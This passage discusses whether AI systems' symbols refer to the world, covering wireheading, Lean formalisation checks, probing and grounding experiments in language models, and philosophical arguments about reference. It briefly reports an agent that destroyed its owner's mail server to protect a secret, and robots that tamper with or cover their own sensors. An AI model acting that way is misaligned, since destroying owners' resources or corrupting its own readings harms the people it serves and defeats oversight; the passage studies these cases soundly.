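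Hibbard's result depends partly on the 1% chance. If the pattern were perfectly regular, an agent that had learned it would no longer need to look at the switches, so it would have no reason to protect its readings. He demonstrated the idea only with examples and did not prove that such agents avoid delusion in general.

A harder problem is that the designer has to state the goal before the agent has learned its model of the environment. She gives a description, such as "the switch that you can't see", and the agent has to find something that fits. The search fails if nothing fits or if several things do. For a goal like "John Smith is healthy", the agent has to identify both the man and his health. Even a robot that looks for "fire in the kitchen" could go wrong. If the fire detector was always right during training, the robot might match "fire" to the detector's state instead of to actual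 fire, just as a network trained only on black cats might treat "cat" as "black".

The environment model may also be wrong or incomplete. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry his hair with it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a real AI agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret, apparently without realising that its owner would then be unable to use the server. This agent was mistaken about how the world works, though nobody had deceived it with a false reading.

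### Would further outcomes reveal the mistake?

These failures are easiest to describe by saying what the symbols were supposed to be about, such as missiles, fires or the problem of 1996. Someone who considers reference unnecessary can reply that further outcomes would reveal the mistakes anyway, as when no missiles arrived in 1960.

Smith's own paper partly supports this reply. He noted that people usually accept a program because it has worked reliably for a long time, and that a proof is at best extra insurance. He also described a robot that reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt. If the robot's internal picture isn't accurate enough, its claw will miss the wheel, and its sensors can detect the miss. *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin 1996), a response to Smith, also mentions computer failures so subtle that only experience revealed them.

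Mathematicians can use further derivations in a similar way. *Formal Conjectures* includes 2,144 small test statements, and if an AI system disproves an easy case that mathematicians know to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a test for problems that have only one answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be unfaithful. In one experiment, this test flagged 5.4% of the statements. Across several experiments, two AI judges agreed that 187 of 225 flagged statements were unfaithful. The judges first considered 17 faithful, but changed their verdicts when told that Lean had accepted two answers.

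Practical outcomes can reveal a system's errors too late to prevent harm. In 1985, the United States was planning a missile defence system with an estimated ten million lines of code, which nobody could test realistically without a nuclear war. Smith argued that a simulation could not replace such a test, because its designers would base it on the same simplified picture of the world as the program.

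Someone also has to decide which outcomes to check. A robot that has covered its smoke detector can go years without detecting smoke. Its owner wants there to be no fire, so she should check the kitchen rather than the detector's readings. People who reject reference can accept this, because they can explain her choice by what she wants without saying what the robot's symbols stand for.

Deriving more theorems from the Lean statement of Problem 124 would not have revealed a mistake, because the statement is true. Bloom identified the mismatch by comparing the 1997 problem with the 1996 one. An inferentialist can describe this mismatch without mentioning referents. One can infer from the harder claim, but not from the easier one, that all sufficiently large numbers are sums of the required kind without any 1s. Zhang and colleagues used a similar test, which treats two Lean statements as equivalent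 if each can be proved from the other. But they needed existing translations to compare new ones with, so they started with 40 that an expert had read and confirmed.

The Thule case is harder to describe without mentioning the world. The staff wanted the station to report missiles only when missiles were coming, but it reported them when the moon rose. This description avoids the word "refers" but still gives the report a condition that has to hold in the sky, however well the program matches its specification. Ramsey and Whyte would call that the report's truth condition.

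## What language models show

Unlike the station at Thule, which had a radar, a language model that has learned only from text has no instrument that measures the world. Any connection between its symbols and boilers or missiles has to come through sentences that people wrote. Searle could only imagine such a system when he described the Chinese room, but researchers can now build one, examine its internal workings and switch off parts of it.

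A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. It transforms these vectors through many layers and then gives every possible next token a probability. During training, a program adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more likely. Companies usually train their chatbots further on people's ratings or on tasks whose results a program can check.

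### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in B's place.

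Bender and Koller thought that A might not notice during small talk that the octopus was replying. But they predicted that it could not help if a bear attacked A and she asked how to defend herself with only some sticks, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. They defined meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. They concluded that a system that learns only from form "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

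This prediction about behaviour is out of date. Bender and Koller tried the request about the bear on GPT-2, a language model of the time, and got nothing useful, but today's chatbots give sensible advice. The comparison with the octopus is imperfect, because the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. A language model's training text includes books about bears, and many chatbots have also learned from pictures and ratings.

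Bender and Koller's claim about meaning has not failed in the same way, because good advice was never supposed to refute it. They said that even if the octopus happened to send a helpful reply, the reply would make sense only because A, the person receiving it, could make sense of it. Every side in the later dispute can explain useful answers, so they do not favour any side on their own.

### What a text full of assertions reveals

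Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues treated part of the question mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). Programmers often write assertions such as `assert x == 4`, which state that two expressions have the same value, so a text with many true assertions contains clues about meaning. Merrill and colleagues studied whether a learner could work out which expressions are equivalent if it could check whether any two have the same value in a given context.

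In simple arithmetic, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent. The expression "2 + 2" has the same value wherever it occurs, so the learner can go through all expressions in a fixed order until it finds the first one equal to "2 + 2", which might be "4". It does the same for every other expression. Two expressions are equivalent exactly when their searches end at the same expression. The method works for any language in which context never changes an expression's value.

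The method fails when a language has variables. For example, "x" and "the smaller of x and 1,000,000" have the same value in every context where x is at most a million. A learner that has checked only such contexts can't tell them apart, and it can never check all contexts. Merrill and colleagues proved that for some languages with variables, no learner can use finitely many checks to determine which expressions have the same value in every context.

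The theorem still holds, but it has turned out to have little bearing on actual models. It concerns guaranteed success in every case, so a model that is usually right doesn't contradict it. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, note that it also relies on strong assumptions that their experiment does not satisfy. Even the positive half of the theorem is weaker than it seems, because a learner can know that "2 + 2" and "4" are equivalent without knowing that either stands for the number four, just as one can translate a sentence into Lewis's Markerese without knowing when it is true.

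### A robot that exists only in text

Jin and Rinard trained a network on programs for Karel, a simple language for steering a robot around a grid. The programs used five commands, which told the robot to move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. Each training example was written entirely as text and gave five starting grids, the grid that should result from each, and a program of six to ten commands that produced those results. After being trained only to predict the next token in 500,000 examples, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

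For the first half of training, the model solved about 10% of the tasks, and at one point it answered every task with nine commands to pick up a marker. It then began to write more varied programs, most of them wrong. Its success rate rose from 25% to over 90% only in the last quarter of training.

The training text didn't include the grids between the start and the end of a program. To test whether the network tracked them anyway, Jin and Rinard trained *probes*, which are small separate classifiers. The probes used the network's internal state after each command to predict which way the robot was facing, how far it was from its starting point and whether an obstacle was in front of it.

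A probe's success is hard to interpret because, if the network merely stored the list of commands, the probe might learn to execute them itself. So Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings and trained new probes to find where the robot would be under those meanings. If the network stored only the list, the new probes should do about as well as the original ones. In the table, the robot starts facing north, and the program is "turn right, move". The scores combine a probe's accuracy on the three questions over all the test programs.

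| Meaning of the commands | Where the robot ends up | Simplest probe | Strongest probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| real | one square east, facing east | 63.2% | 82.3% |
| left and right swapped | one square west, facing west | 57.3% | 80.6% |
| scrambled ("turn right" means move, "move" means turn left) | one square north, facing west | 53.1% | 76.1% |

The probes did best with the real meanings, which is good evidence that the network encoded more than the commands. The evidence is clearest for the simplest probe, because it can compute the least on its own. The strongest probe lost only 1.7 points when left and right were swapped, perhaps because it could calculate the swapped position from the real one.

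Jin and Rinard also suggest that the network encodes where the robot will be after commands the network has not yet written, but the evidence is thin. Two commands ahead, the strongest probe scored 77.3%, slightly better than the 75.6% from knowing the present situation perfectly and assuming it won't change. One command ahead, the probe scored 79.2%, below the 83.9% from the same assumption.

Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning from programs accompanied by tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to interpret the tests. Nobody equipped this network to do so. The result therefore counts against the view that predicting text can teach a network only which strings tend to occur together. It favours the view that internal states can come to track something through learning, without an interpreter's help.

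But the states track a structure in the model-theoretic sense, and the experiment has no robot to connect that structure to the world. Kowalski could say that the network keeps these states because they help it match strings with strings, and nothing in the experiment rules that out.

### From the scene to the spoken word

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) addressed reference more directly by separating words for things in a scene from words in speech. They used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes such as "child takes book from mother". The network received one token for "book" in the notes and a different token for "book" in speech, so it could connect the two only by learning.

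In one test, the notes said that a child had asked for a new book, and the child's speech began "I love this". If the network had made the connection, it should find the spoken word "book" less surprising here than when the notes mentioned a toy. Wu and colleagues measured this with *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a word. The network's gain from a matching scene is

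gain = surprisal after the wrong scene − surprisal after the right scene.

If the network gives "book" a probability of 2% after the toy and 8% after the book, the gain is log(0.08/0.02), or about 1.39. Wu and colleagues averaged this gain over 100 nouns, each tested in ten contexts and compared with 99 wrong words.

The gain grew during training in Transformers, the usual design for language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer design. It barely grew in LSTMs, an older design. Simple association explains only part of the growth. Early in training, the gain was largest for nouns whose two tokens often occurred close together. Later, this correlation weakened while the gain kept rising.

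Wu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. Transformers contain *attention heads*, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Late in training, an average of about seven heads in the middle layers carried information from the scene word to the position where the network predicts the spoken word. Switching them off raised the surprisal of the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of other heads left it almost unchanged, at 4.76.

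Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs in place of written notes. A separate vision network, trained without text, turned each photograph into vectors. The gain was smaller, but the same kind of head contributed to it. Switching these heads off raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off other heads raised it to 8.11. LLaVA, a full-sized model for images and text, has similar heads, but Wu and colleagues did not systematically test the effect of switching them off.

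By switching the heads off, Wu and colleagues showed that the network uses the connection, which Jin and Rinard's probes could not show. It is less clear what the network is connecting. In the first experiment, the "scene" is a description that somebody wrote, and Wu and colleagues accept that the result can be seen as symbols connected with other symbols. The photographs are better evidence because their content depends on what was in front of the camera.

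This supports Harnad's idea that a network can learn to link names with sensory input, and the system needed no training specifically for this. But it meets only part of his standard, because a system that predicts the word "book" from a picture of one cannot yet pick up a book or distinguish it from everything it might be confused with.

### Orbits without gravity

Both of these networks learned something that helped them predict. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested how far this goes in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a Transformer on simulated solar systems until it could predict the positions of the planets almost perfectly. The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, by which the force between two bodies is

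F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Someone who knows this law can calculate forces as well as orbits.

Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further to output the forces on the planets, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. The resulting formulas looked nothing like Newton's law, and they differed between samples of solar systems. The network had apparently learned to continue orbits without learning the law behind them.

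Similarly, networks trained on the board game Othello tended to treat two positions alike if both allowed the same next moves, even when the pieces on the board were different. A network doesn't need to distinguish such positions to predict a legal move.

So accurate prediction is not enough to show that a network has a concept of force. A network without that concept may still have states that represent the positions of planets. Kepler described planetary orbits without Newton's law, and he was certainly talking about planets. These results fit the view that content depends on what a system needed to succeed. Jin and Rinard's network could hardly write correct programs without keeping track of the robot, but a network can predict orbits without representing forces.

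### Information and selection

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think a language model's internal states can refer in roughly this way. Harnad had asked how symbols get their meaning, but language models compute with vectors, and the title of their 2023 paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, gave the new version of his question its name. They distinguished five things that people call "grounding", including links with the senses, links among words and understanding between speakers. They consider only one of the five essential, the link between a representation and what it represents.

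In the final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they set two conditions for this link, which they take from teleosemantics:

- The state carries information about the thing, through a causal chain that may be long and indirect.
- Evolution, learning or training has given the state the function of carrying this information, because the information helped the system.

Suppose a model's training text includes the power plant's logs. Boiler 2 affected the sensor, the sensor affected what the engineers wrote, and what they wrote affected the model. An internal state that becomes active when the text is about boiler 2 might therefore carry information about boiler 2. People also depend on such chains, as when they learn about quarks or ancient cities from books, but a text-only model depends on them for everything.

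For the second condition, the 2023 text emphasised training on human feedback and models' ability to pick up new tasks from their instructions. Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of the final version still treats further training as the clearest case. When developers train a model to give accurate answers, its success depends on how the world is. The model's internal states meet the condition if they survive this training because they help it produce true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction alone can be enough in narrow domains with strict rules, such as board games.

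Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that a model can refer without a camera or a body, and that having one does not guarantee that it refers. If engineers attach a language model to a robot but a separate program moves the arms, the model's states do not refer to anything new. They can refer to new things when training rewards the whole system for what its movements achieve, as in some recent robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that any of these systems has a mind or understands language, and they add that the contents of a system's states may not match any human concept.

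Jin and Rinard's result supports their tentative claim about narrow domains, although their network tracks a grid made of text. Evidence for the main claim is harder to find, since it would have to show that particular states survived further training because they carried information about the world. The networks tested most closely by Jin and Rinard and by Wu and colleagues had learned only by prediction.

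Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of their summary, also worried that the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller seem to meet both conditions, since engineers adjust its settings too until it works well. One can accept that such a controller represents something very simple, or follow Shea and add conditions, such as requiring the system to achieve its outcome from many different inputs.

### Can grounding be borrowed?

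Harnad was not persuaded, but his *Vector Grounding?* comments only on the abstract of the 2023 version, and he had skimmed the rest. He agrees that most words get their meaning through other words. A person blind from birth can learn a great deal about colour from people who see, but in his view she understands them because she has already tied enough other words to what she can hear, touch and do. A model trained only on text has no such words, so its grounding would have to be "indirect all the way down".

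He doesn't think vectors make a difference either, since arithmetic with vectors also manipulates arbitrary shapes. He thinks a robot might understand its words if it could learn to recognise and handle enough of the things they stand for.

The two sides disagree partly because they address different questions. Harnad asks whether words mean anything *to* the model, while Coelho Mollo and Millière leave understanding aside. Both could be right about a text-only model, just as the clerk at the power plant could pass on slips that refer to boiler 2 without understanding them. But they do conflict over what connects a word with its referent. Harnad says it is the ability to recognise and manipulate the thing, while Coelho Mollo and Millière say it is information plus a history of selection.

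Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, offer a more formal argument that models only borrow their grounding. They compare two ways in which a person in some situation h can get an answer. She can consult reliable texts and interpret them, which gives a set of propositions P_human(h). Or she can ask a model and interpret its output, which gives a set P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if

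P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

so that it contains nothing she could not have got from the texts. Any proposition in the model's set but not in the other counts as a hallucination.

This definition separates hallucination from falsehood. Suppose the plant's otherwise reliable manual gives 180 degrees as the limit for boiler 2, but the real limit is 160. A model that outputs 180 is wrong but does not hallucinate. If nothing in the texts supports 160, a model that outputs it hallucinates even though the number is correct.

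Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models "circumvent" the grounding problem rather than solve it, because they use text that people have already grounded. In their diagram, an arrow for experience connects people with the world, but no such arrow connects the model with it. They apply the same argument to Wu and colleagues. They argue that a photograph is another representation, so a network that connects the word "book" with pixels still hasn't connected it with a book.

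This is a plausible account of where a text-only model's connection to the world comes from, and Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree that the connection runs through people. It remains open whether borrowed reference is still reference. A historian's word "Caesar" is also connected to Caesar only through texts. Floridi and colleagues could answer, as Harnad would, that the historian has other words with a direct connection to the world. But if "Caesar" can refer without a direct connection, it is not obvious why a model's words can't. The diagram does not help answer this, because its authors decided which arrows to draw.

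Their argument about cameras is weaker. Light from a boiler causes the pixels in an image, much as it causes signals in an engineer's eye. If the pixels are only representations, we need a reason to think the signals in the eye are something more. Floridi and colleagues point to the richness of human experience, its ties with action, and people's accountability to one another for what they say. These may be necessary for understanding, but it is less clear that they are necessary for reference.

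### The argument from missing intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that these outputs have even a meaning borrowed from human speakers. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if someone produces them with certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because Sita intended it to, even though her listeners would naturally take it to mean a cricket bat, which would make her sentence true.

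They extend this to words that do not seem ambiguous. Any string of letters could belong to many possible languages, and something has to settle which one a speaker is using. In British English, for example, "boot" can mean part of a car, while in Canadian English it means something to wear. Speakers need not think about this consciously, as long as the right concept explains why they used the word.

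Their main opponents are *externalists*, who hold that facts outside a speaker's mind determine what her words refer to. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. She can refer to Peano because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him. Language models pick up names from the same community, so Mandelkern and Linzen see no reason why the models' words should not refer too.

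Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that Lucy refers to Peano, but think the name's history is not enough for this and that she must also intend to use the name as others do. They cite Kripke, who pointed out that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would be starting a new use of the name and no longer referring to the emperor.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose an account of reference that does not rely on intentions. In their view, a name that an AI system uses can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received with that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object, using the name "Muhammad" as an example. If most of that information came from the boxer Muhammad Ali, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score would, on this view, be talking about Ali.

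Inferentialists might say that a model at least means *and* by "and", since it follows the rules for the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electronic circuit can follow the same pattern, with its output on exactly when both inputs are on, without asserting anything. They argue that a word counts as "and" only if it connects sentences that already say something.

Those who consider a chatbot's output meaningless still have to explain how people learn so much from it. They answer that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell a sentence. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and the output mentions a bat, she takes "bat" to mean the animal because no other meaning would be relevant. Since this explanation can account for any useful answer, useful answers are not evidence for or against the theory.

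The claim that models lack the right intentions is the weaker half of the argument. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support it partly by saying that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant, but that is true only when the token enters the network. Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that a Transformer updates each token's vector using the tokens around it, so "Paris" gets different vectors in a sentence about the Louvre and a sentence about Texas. The same process could distinguish the boxer from the man with the credit score.

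By their own account of unconscious attitudes, an implicit belief needs only internal units that correspond to things and vary with them, and an implicit intention is just a connection from such units to behaviour. Jin and Rinard found something like the units, and Wu and colleagues found something like the connection. This is far from showing that a model intends to talk about bats, but it means the question has to be tested by experiment, because it can't be settled from the structure of the network alone.

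Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument that does not depend on these details. They imagine a community that uses the same sentences as English speakers, in the same patterns, but with wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would be identical to one trained on ours, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning.

This argument repeats the reshuffled power plant example. Externalists can reply, as causal theorists did to Putnam, that two identical models could refer to different things because their training texts had different histories. The argument still shows that no one can tell what a model's words refer to by examining the model alone, or even by matching its embeddings with another model's.

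### Norms and profiles

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that the symbol grounding problem does not apply to language models. He traces the problem to the theory that the mind is a computer manipulating inner symbols, since anyone who holds that theory has to explain what gives the symbols meaning. Words in a natural language, he argues, raise the problem only if one presupposes a questionable theory of meaning. Unless we assume that language models run on such inner symbols, we have no reason to think that they face the problem.

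According to Floridi and colleagues, Gubelmann holds that training on feedback brings models into practices governed by norms, and so gives their words meaning in Wittgenstein's sense of use. They reply that people use models within such practices, but that this does not make the models participants. Brandom's idea of scorekeeping helps show where they disagree. Unlike a parrot, a chatbot can give reasons for a claim and withdraw it when someone objects. But if an engineer shuts down the wrong boiler on a chatbot's advice, her colleagues hold her responsible, not the chatbot.

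Rhee accepts the question but thinks most answers treat reference too simply, as a link between one word and one thing. When we judge that someone is referring to Paris, we rely on many of their abilities, such as describing it in different ways, distinguishing it from Paris in Texas, accepting corrections and continuing a conversation about it. Rhee calls this structure of abilities a *referential profile*. People build such profiles partly by seeing and remembering. Language models can at best inherit them from text, as patterns spread over many numbers.

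A system's profile may include some of these abilities and lack others, which suggests that reference could be partial. Rhee does not propose a scale, however, or say how much of a profile is enough for reference.

His most striking evidence comes from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who in 2024 found an internal feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature did not belong to any one of the words "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", and amplifying it made the model bring up the bridge in all kinds of contexts.

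This finding is compatible with all the positions. Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that the feature carries information about the bridge, Floridi and colleagues can say that it reflects how people write about the bridge, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that it is a mechanism for producing certain strings. Amplifying the feature changes the text in the same way whichever of them is right. Rhee himself claims only a derivative kind of reference.

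### When the result changes the model

These disputes mostly concern models that have learned from text. Suppose such a model is completing the sentence "Boiler 2 is …" and gives "hot" a probability of 0.6 and "cold" a probability of 0.4. If the training text continues with "hot", the standard rule for text prediction raises the score of "hot" in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and lowers the score of "cold" by the same amount. The boiler's temperature is not part of this calculation. Training on results differs because something other than the next word then determines which internal states are kept.

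In another kind of training, the model chooses an answer and someone checks it. If the model chooses "cold" and the boiler is cold, training makes "cold" more likely, regardless of what the logs record. The table compares several kinds of training in a case where boiler 2 is cold but its sensor is broken, so the logs list it as hot and the staff say it is hot.

| Kind of training | What strengthens an answer | Answer that it favours |
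|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | it matches the logs | "hot" |
| Ratings | the staff approve of it | "hot" |
| Automatic check of the sensor | it matches the reading | "hot" |
| Check of the boiler itself | it matches the boiler | "cold" |

Only the last kind allows the boiler's behaviour to correct the model when people are wrong. It works much like the urns in the signalling game, where players repeat whatever succeeded, but the model's words already have a long history of use.

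Such training gives Coelho Mollo and Millière their best case, because the boiler's condition itself helps determine which states survive. Training on human ratings supports their view less well. People reward answers they believe, so a state could survive because it tracks the raters' opinions. Those opinions usually match the facts, which is why ratings improve accuracy, but this also makes it hard to tell whether the state's function is to track the facts or the opinions. Philosophers faced the same problem in deciding whether a frog's visual state represents flies or small, dark, moving things.

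A check of the boiler is harder for Floridi and colleagues to explain. In their diagram, everything that shapes a model begins with text that people wrote. If the boiler can change the model, the diagram needs an arrow from the world to the model. They do discuss models that learn by acting in an environment, and object that such systems still receive only digital representations. But this objection is about what the model takes in, and the boiler would affect which of the model's states survive even if the model never received a reading.

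Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to revise their description of training, because a model rewarded for correct answers has learned to do something other than predict tokens. They write that, from start to finish, training teaches language models to predict tokens, and that any intention a model had would be an intention to do that. They could still insist that a reward does not create an intention, and these experiments don't settle whether it does.

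Harnad's objection is also somewhat weaker, because correction no longer comes only through words. But a single number marking an answer right or wrong doesn't enable a model to recognise a boiler. By his standard, robots that learn from the results of their movements are more promising than chatbots that learn from checked answers.

The results that are easiest to check are in mathematics and programming, where the check is usually another formal system, such as Lean's kernel or a set of tests for a program. A model trained on Lean's verdicts learns what Lean accepts, even if the formal statement misstates the intended theorem. This kind of training can make a model's states correspond closely to a structure, as in Jin and Rinard's experiment, without connecting them to anything outside it.

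A method like Armstrong's could test the more interesting cases. Researchers could train one copy of a model on checks of the sensor and another on checks of the boiler, in a plant where the two sometimes disagree. They could then warm the sensor's wire while the boiler is cold, see which internal states change in each copy, and test how switching those states off affects the answers. Someone who considers reference unnecessary could describe every result in terms of boilers, wires and strings, but would still have to mention the boiler to explain why the two copies differ.
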